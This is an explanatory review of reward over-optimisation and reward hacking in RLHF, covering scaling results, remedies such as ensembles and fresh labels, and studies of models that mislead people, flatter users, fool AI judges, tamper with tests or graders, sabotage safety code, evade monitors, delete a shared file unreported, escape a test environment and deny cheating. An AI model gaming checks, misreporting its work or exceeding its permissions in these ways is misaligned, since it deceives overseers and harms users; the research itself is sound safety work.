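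Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, while in reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

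### Larger proxies, larger policies and the KL penalty

Larger proxies could be optimised further before answers got worse. In reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted every proxy size, and *b* fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. A single pass through four times as many comparisons gave much better results than four passes through the original set, which did no better than one pass.

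Policy size had little effect on the point at which further optimisation made answers worse. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy score and gold score. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though the results suggest that the limit comes mainly from the evaluator.

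The gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What ten times as many comparisons buys

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one based on their upper bound for the gain in true quality, σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}). In their formula, the gain grows as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget *K* and, roughly, the logarithm of the number of comparisons *M*.

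The data half of the bound uses the fact that the best of *m* draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln *m*) above the mean. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. In the proof's simplified model, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2*pM*. The KL half is similar, because a budget of *K* nats allows roughly as much selection as choosing among e^*K* answers.

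Suppose half of all answers are relevant, so that 2*pM* equals *M*, and the KL budget is ample. The ceiling is 4.54σ with 30,000 comparisons and 5.02σ with 300,000, so ten times the labelling raises it by about 11%. If only 1% of answers are relevant, both ceilings are lower and the increase is 17%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy on 128 new prompts, using up to 8,192 samples.

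For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality (*R*²). The plain logarithm explained almost as much, 99.0%, while the square root of *M* explained 80.3% and *M* itself 57.1%. The plain logarithm fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy, but statistical tests favoured the square root of the logarithm for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. The experiment is strong evidence that returns on comparisons diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact curve. Each fit had a free starting level, so the 11% applies to the theoretical ceiling, not to measured gains.

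The researchers enlarged the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the wider range of subjects. They selected answers with best-of-n, which reaches only 8 nats of KL divergence at 8,192 samples, or reweighted sampled answers as an ideal version of reinforcement learning would, but did not train a policy. The experiments therefore test how quality grows with data, but not the advice to match the KL budget to the logarithm of the data.

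### The mismatch moves to the evaluator

Training a language model on its own text removes exposure bias, but a similar mismatch appears in the reward model. Developers train the reward model on answers from the SFT model, but during reinforcement learning it scores answers from a policy that resembles the SFT model less and less.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the old answers may not solve this. Suppose quality rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, and the reward model can only represent straight lines. If all the old answers are shorter than 200 words, the best line slopes upwards, however many comparisons are used to fit it. Once training has lengthened the answers to 400 words, the best line slopes downwards. A real reward model is far more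 flexible, but as long as it can't match human preferences everywhere, the best fit for old answers will generally differ from the best fit for new ones.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small policy to write summaries and checked how often the proxy and the gold model agreed about its latest answers. As the KL divergence grew, the proxy's accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing. The proxy also gave more and more answers an advantage with the wrong sign, so updates made poor answers more likely and good ones less likely. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this kind of error "decision-dependent", because the optimisation determines which unfamiliar answers the reward model scores.

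Evaluators don't always lose accuracy this way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters against an AI judge whose scores had been adjusted to match the probability that an answer was right. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy, and the gap showed no sign of widening. The run was short and used questions with known answers, which make it easier to check whether a judge's confidence is justified.

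### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to lose accuracy. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the reference summaries.

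Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, as Gao and colleagues had also found. Under loose constraints, the models were often at their best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted them about equally well. The smallest model got worse soonest, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

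Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that the comparisons don't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy could meet this condition by writing A and B half the time each, or by almost always writing C and keeping A and B equally likely. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences absent from the data.

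A developer would not notice this from the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, accuracy at predicting the labellers' choices had no visible relation to the quality of the summaries. A limited set of comparisons covers only a tiny part of what a policy could write, and dropping the reward model does not remove this underlying difficulty.

### Holding the policy back

The simplest remedies are a KL penalty and early stopping. In Ono and colleagues' summarisation runs, ordinary reinforcement learning with a 1-billion-parameter model reached its best gold score at about 100 nats and then deteriorated, so stopping there would have kept the best version. With a penalty ten times lower, the gold score collapsed. Ackermann and colleagues also found that tuning the penalty improved results, though a better reward model improved them further.

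The peak is hard to find without a gold model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that developers usually can't query the true reward freely and have to tune their settings on a small number of samples. If the share of answers that people prefer to a reference falls from 60% to 57%, a developer needs about 2,200 judgements of each version to detect the drop at two standard errors. At $1 or more per human comparison, one such check costs over $4,000, which is affordable occasionally but not every few updates.

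The developer also cannot look up a safe distance, because the location of the peak depends on the models, the data and the algorithm. Gao and colleagues add that KL divergence is a crude measure of distance, because a policy can move far without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the direction of training instead of the distance. They fine-tune the model for a few steps on clean examples, record the main directions in which its weights move, then let reinforcement learning move the weights only in those directions. They tested this on mathematics problems with a loophole planted in the prompt. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's true score peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero by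 the second pass through the data. With five permitted directions, it was still 0.529. This preliminary study used one model with 3 billion parameters, and a planted loophole may be easier to block than the many small errors of a learned reward model.

### Ensembles and pessimism

Several reward models trained separately should agree about familiar answers and disagree more about unfamiliar ones. Developers can use the disagreement as a warning and lower the score of any answer on which the models differ. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of doing this are versions of one formula:

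$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The average is over the plausible scores for the answer, such as those from the members of an ensemble. β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose one reward model gives an answer 2 points and another gives it 0. With β at 10, the combined score is 0.95, close to the mean. With β at 1 it is 0.57, and with β at 0.1 it is 0.07, close to the lower score. An answer that both models score at 0.8 ranks below the disputed answer when β is 10 and above it when β is 1.

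Ono and colleagues compared an ensemble of three reward models with several other remedies. The table shows the percentage of answers that the gold model preferred to a reference answer, for two models that wrote summaries and two that followed general instructions.

| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
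| SFT only | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On general instructions, ordinary reinforcement learning left both models worse than the SFT models they started from. With the ensemble, they ended up roughly level with the SFT models. On summaries, the ensemble did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. Its members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the comparison fair, but using larger members did not solve the problem for Pythia. Adding more members also can't fix an error that they all share. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that a policy can still exploit such errors.

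AdvPO estimates uncertainty from a single reward model and optimises a pessimistic version of its score. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, to make it more robust. Ono and colleagues' SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change before an answer's advantage switched sign. If that amount is Δ, the method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. With ε at 0.1, an answer with Δ = 1 keeps 90% of its advantage, one with Δ = 0.2 keeps half, and one with Δ = 0.05 has its advantage reversed.

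This worked best with small reward models and little data. It did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, where BSPO was clearly better, and it could not prevent a collapse when the KL penalty was very weak. The researchers also chose every method's settings using the gold model's scores. A developer without a gold model would probably choose worse settings, so the scores in the table overstate how well all the tuned methods would do in practice.

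Pessimism can help best-of-n too. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network's prediction error is larger for unusual answers, and the method subtracts this error from the answer's score. They used an open reward model to choose among a 3-billion-parameter model's answers and obtained the following accuracies, first at the best number of samples and then at 512.

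| Selection by | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Varied hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

These losses at 512 samples are much larger than the flat curve in the worked example would suggest, because this reward model predicted correctness poorly. On the two harder sets, ignoring its score and choosing the most ordinary answer worked best. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from demoting badly formatted answers. In one of the researchers' examples, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A penalty on unusual answers also makes it harder to find good answers that nobody has demonstrated,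 which is one of the main reasons for using an evaluator.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models did more reward hacking during reinforcement learning if they had first been trained more conservatively on a fixed data set, which kept them closer to the reference policy. The hacking occurred when the policy wrote answers unfamiliar to the reward model. Developers often assume that such conservative training makes the later reinforcement learning safer.

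### Fresh comparisons on current answers

Another approach is to update the reward model during training, which Ackermann and colleagues do without new labels. Partway through, they refit it to the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the policy has become more likely to write. If each answer in a pair has become ten times more likely, the pair should count a hundred times as much. With two such corrections, the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter summariser rose from 62.9% to 73.6%.

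Most of that gain may come instead from a change to the KL penalty. At each correction, the researchers reset the penalty to measure distance from the latest policy rather than the original one. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The researchers also flattened the weights, because extreme weights make the fit unstable, until a pair with a weight of 100 counted less than 1% more than a pair with a weight of 1. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model to the policy's latest answers during training, and reports faster learning and better results on new prompts.

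Collecting new labels is the more direct solution. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the whole cycle four times with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the labels. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence.

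Fresh data helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. Training each reward model only on the latest round's comparisons still gave much better results than the first round. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though the amount of training grows with every round. Averaging the scores of successive reward models added little when the models had 70 million parameters, but combining them helped more at 160 million.

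Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable choice, although it discards what the policy has learned. A policy that continued from the previous round could not recover once it had over-optimised.

Improvement slowed after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had derived diminishing returns from their formula. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k* with unchanged coefficients, the total gain is

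$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\ln\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

The extra term grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For the same total distance, a second round adds 0.69*bd*, a third 0.41*bd* and a fourth 0.29*bd*. The formula matches Wolf and colleagues' results only loosely, because it assumes that each round continues from the last, and their best results came from restarting.

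Fresh comparisons have the strongest case among these remedies because they correct the mismatch itself, while KL limits and pessimism keep the policy away from answers the reward model can't score reliably. But fresh comparisons also bring back the need for repeated labelling.

### What a gold model can't show about people

A gold model is itself a reward model, so it may be less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. The curve labelled "true quality" may therefore be least reliable far from the starting policy, where over-optimisation is most severe. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy both give high scores to the same bad answers, those answers will count as improvements and the study will underestimate the damage.

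The gold model is also far more consistent than a group of labellers, and in most of these experiments it always picks the higher-scoring answer. Dubois and colleagues found with AlpacaFarm that labels that are too consistent don't reproduce the over-optimisation seen with human data. When Aouad and colleagues introduced random errors by changing about a third of their labels, the steeply diminishing returns remained. But people's errors are not purely random, since labellers may share a preference for confident or long answers.

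Labellers don't always choose what they want, so even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly could reward the wrong behaviour. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The people who judged the clips preferred that behaviour, so a perfect predictor of their choices would have rewarded it too. A gold-model experiment can't reveal this kind of failure, because it treats the gold model's preferences as the truth.

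## What models learn when the evaluator can be fooled

To find out whether training teaches a model to fool people, researchers need questions with known answers. They can then have people judge the model's work under ordinary conditions and compare those judgments with the known answers.

### People who judge in a hurry

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave participants three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. The model either answered questions about a long passage or wrote computer programs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made its answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs.

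An increase of that size makes approval a much weaker sign that an answer is right. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and people accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. A third of the accepted answers are then wrong. If people start accepting 64% of the wrong ones, that share rises to 44%, even though the model makes no more mistakes than before.

The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers by selecting evidence from the passage or inventing it. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that participants tried. The reward depended on whether an answer looked right, so training made answers look more correct, though nobody had intended to reward deception. The participants were short of time, as paid labellers often are, so the study doesn't show that the same answers would mislead an expert with plenty of time.

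People can also reward the wrong thing without making a factual mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

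OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with some users had favoured the update. A few expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. More time would not have improved the users' ratings, because they recorded what users liked, and people like flattery. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the new reward's effect, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

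### AI judges that approve empty answers

An AI judge can read an answer in full and still accept it when it contains no solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a language model judged whether the policy's answers agreed with reference answers. The policy's answers shrank to a stock phrase for introducing a solution, with no solution after it, and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then tried similar empty answers on other judges, including leading commercial models, and many of those judges also accepted them surprisingly often.

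This judge had the correct answer in its prompt, so more information would not have helped. The researchers trained a new judge with about 20,000 extra examples of empty openings, all labelled as incorrect, and it rarely accepted them. This fixed a flaw the researchers already knew about. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists several other ways policies have learned to exploit judges in earlier experiments: cheating too subtly for the judge to notice, impersonating the judge, and using their tools to get round it.

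Rubrics narrow the judge's task, and in Dash and colleagues' experiment a checklist helped a small judge considerably. But a policy gets no reward for qualities the rubric leaves out.

### Agents that can reach the checker

Persuasive wording does not affect a programmatic checker, but an agent with access to files and tools can sometimes reach the checker or the answers it uses. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested how often 13 models from four developers take such shortcuts when an honest solution is available.

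The agents clean data and train a model on it, search logs, speed up programs or reconstruct lost records. Their instructions don't mention cheating. One program recomputes the correct result, and another searches the record of each run for exploits, such as reading the grader's private files, inventing intermediate results or altering the code that measures performance. A run can therefore reach the correct result and still count as an exploit. Each task also has a harder version with the same loopholes, in which an honest solution typically takes 23 steps instead of 12.

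| Model | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, cheating also rose sharply at the fifth task, the first with a hidden test that the agent can't run.

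DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share the same base model, so they are the most informative pair. The sample sizes suggest that their rates correspond to about 2 exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero, in roughly 275 scored items. But they share no post-training. V3 learned from demonstrations and some reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to cheat, or V3's other training may have suppressed the base model's tendency to do so. A model can go through reinforcement learning and still cheat very rarely on such tasks, as the Claude models did.

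Some of the published figures are inconsistent. V3's reported rate on one family of tasks is 0.4%, which would be less than one exploit in the roughly 60 steps per family. The 13 standard rates average 4.6%, yet the paper gives 6.5% as its overall baseline. These discrepancies are a reason to ignore small differences between models, but they are much smaller than the 13-point gap between V3 and R1-Zero.

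### Fewer than 200 bad demonstrations

Training the same model in different ways gives better evidence about causes. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this with small open models. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and can edit both. Apart from a small reward for formatting, it is rewarded only if the test passes. A separate program, which has no influence on training, checks the arithmetic against the original puzzle. A solution counts as cheating if it passes the test without solving the puzzle.

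They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models. Two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle, so a loophole alone was usually not enough to make a model cheat.

They then added a round of SFT on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, selected because they passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated after SFT, but reinforcement learning then made cheating common in several of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, now cheated on 96.3% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat, and Qwen3-4B's cheating rate stayed below 20%.

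The few bad demonstrations even influenced how the model cheated. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tampered with the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without demonstrations instead changed the puzzle to fit an answer it could calculate.

The experiment weakens the simple view that demonstrations are safe and scoring is risky, because the same flawed test first let the bad demonstrations into the data and then rewarded the model for copying them. The model rarely cheated after SFT, but reinforcement learning made cheating its main strategy.

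Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, also trained models directly, on simple grid games in which the visible score differs from a hidden measure of safe behaviour. In models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning widened the gap between the two. The researchers attribute this to a lack of exploration, since a capable model soon finds a strategy that scores well and stops trying others. Their prompts did not state the goal of the game, so part of the gap may come from that omission. In a racing game, telling an untrained model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, against a maximum of about 45.

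### From one loophole to other misbehaviour

The models from *Countdown-Code* also cheated on ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave them problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test, with some test cases visible and others hidden. Among solutions that passed the visible cases, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any training to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models now cheated by writing code that worked only for the visible cases, rather than by tampering with a test. An AI monitor identified the cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

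*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage experiment in which researchers at Anthropic looked for more serious effects.

1. They took a pretrained model and taught it about possible ways to cheat, through either synthetic documents or its prompt.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which those methods worked.
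3. Once it had learned to cheat, they tested it in situations that had nothing to do with passing coding tests.

The model did several things that nobody had trained it to do. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

The researchers suggest that pretraining text associates cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to cheat also learns some of that conduct. They tested this by adding a line to the training prompt that told the model exploiting the tests was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the reward and the cheating stayed the same and only the prompt's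 description of the cheating changed.

Preventing the cheating also worked, as did making safety training more varied. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. The study shows that the habit can spread from realistic tasks, but not how often this happens, because the researchers supplied the cheats and picked vulnerable tasks.

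Cheating can also spread without any training. Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Among agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The models' weights never changed, so this effect depends on the agents' context, whereas a habit learned in training persists in every new conversation.

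### Does the model aim at the score?

A model that cheats may have learned a few tricks or a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. Researchers call this general strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tune one copy of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy gets documents with the two preferences exchanged. Both copies then do the same tasks. With *R* for how often a copy shows behaviour *f*, the measure is

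$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where *R*₁ comes from the copy that believes the grader prefers *f*, and *R*₂ from the copy that believes the other party does. A positive value means the model sides with the grader.

The documents need to mention both the grader and the users because models may infer one party's taste from the other's. If the documents mentioned only the grader's taste, a model might assume that users shared it and follow it to please them. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

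They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised its supervisor that it will be honest but can complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
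| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In the late version, the belief about the grader changed the odds of breaking the promise by a factor of about 68, compared with 2 in the early version. On average, the models also sided with the grader more over the run on questions of coding style, which had no right answer. Their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little, so they were not just becoming more responsive to the documents in general. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

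The o3 results come from one training run, and the released model also had safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and found no effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards (RLVR). The o3 run may have been longer, or its tasks may have given more clues about the grader. Until someone tests these differences separately, the finding applies to o3 and not to reinforcement learning in general.

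Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical theory of how training pressures make traits like these more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, for the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many tasks. Suppose 1,000 updates are split equally among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in 100 updates, but with 100 kinds of task it can be reinforced in only 10. Working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced in all 1,000 updates in both cases.

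If the prediction is right, adding more kinds of task could reduce narrow tricks while encouraging reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that training can remove a habit only if the habit sometimes scores worse than the intended behaviour, so training has little to correct in a model that predicts its grader well. This need not conflict with Anthropic's finding that varied safety training helped, since that training can reward good behaviour in situations where the cheating model would otherwise misbehave.

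### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

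| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The report also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security test.

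Reinforcement learning is a standard part of training such models, so its use alone can't explain why their rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%. Even among Google's models, the highest rate is nearly eight times the lowest. But Gray Swan compared finished models that differ in size, data, tasks, graders and safety training, so the table can't show which of these differences matter, or whether a model with a low rate was trained with better graders or had bad behavior trained out later.

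A low cheating rate may mean that the model is honest or that it recognises the test. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models noticing that they were being tested and choosing their actions accordingly. Even at a rate of 0.8% per run, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 similar runs, though Gray Swan's scenarios may offer more temptation than everyday work.

Other tests produce a different ranking. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five models on cybersecurity tasks. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of attempts, with the two Claude models lowest and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 highest. AISI treats these figures as minimums because the AI monitor it used can miss cases. It concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a model is trained, not only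 on how capable it is. OpenAI leads Gray Swan's tracker with newer models tested on different tasks, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much progress it has made.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found serious misreporting of success in about 2% of 8,600 real-world coding sessions, and serious attempts to evade monitoring in about 2%.

### Closing loopholes and cleaning the data

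The most direct remedy is to make the test harder to cheat. Thaman did this by protecting the grader's files, restricting what the agent could read, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman applied these measures to finished models, so the drop reflects fewer chances to cheat and doesn't show that the models' tendency to cheat had weakened. During training, closing a loophole also prevents that form of cheating from being rewarded. But good graders are expensive, and Thaman expects hardening to help less as models find subtler exploits.

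The best remedy in *Countdown-Code* was to check the demonstrations' answers directly instead of relying on the test. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before SFT, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy. Developers need a reliable check to do this, but they have to run it only once.

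Instructions were less dependable. A strict warning against changing the tests suppressed cheating, but honest success fell to zero, and a milder warning left it near 40%. Inoculation prompting nearly eliminated cheating once the model was in use, but honest success fell early in training and only partly recovered.

Penalties worked better. The researchers gave an honest solution 1 point, a failure 0 and a detected cheat 1 − *p*, with *p* at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. GRPO's method of calculating advantages helps explain why larger penalties were more effective. In a group of one cheat and three failures, the size of the penalty makes no difference, just as the size of the reward for abstaining made no difference in *KARL*. If an honest solution replaces one of the failures, the cheat's advantage is +0.70 with *p* at 0.25 and −0.15 with *p* at 0.75. So a partial penalty discourages cheating only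 in groups where the model also solves the puzzle honestly. Penalties also reduced cheating on HumanEval, from 38% to 15%.

### Better-informed judges

Penalizing cheating requires a monitor to detect it, and a model can learn to exploit the monitor too. Detection is easy in *Countdown-Code* because every cheat changes a file the model should have left alone. Hu and colleagues warn that with a less reliable monitor, penalties can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They propose keeping what the model learns from detected cheats in a separate set of weights, which developers delete after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheats the monitor had missed, but they used only small models and simple monitors.

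Judges can look at more than the finished answer. Thaman's classifier read the full record of each run, and a manual check of 50 runs it had passed found no missed exploits. But a sample of 50 can't rule out exploits in about 6% of passed runs. Since most runs pass, missed exploits could still be as common as detected ones.

A model's written reasoning helps evaluators detect cheating only when the model mentions it there. In Thaman's test, models with visible reasoning gave no explicit rationale for 28% of their exploits. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that used a monitor to look inside Claude Opus 4.8's network. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompts nor the model's written output mentioned grading.

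### Rewarding an admission of failure

Asking models whether they cheated is also unreliable, because they often deny it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models AISI tested would not admit it. If admitting to cheating lowers the score, training encourages a model to hide it, much as graders that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing.

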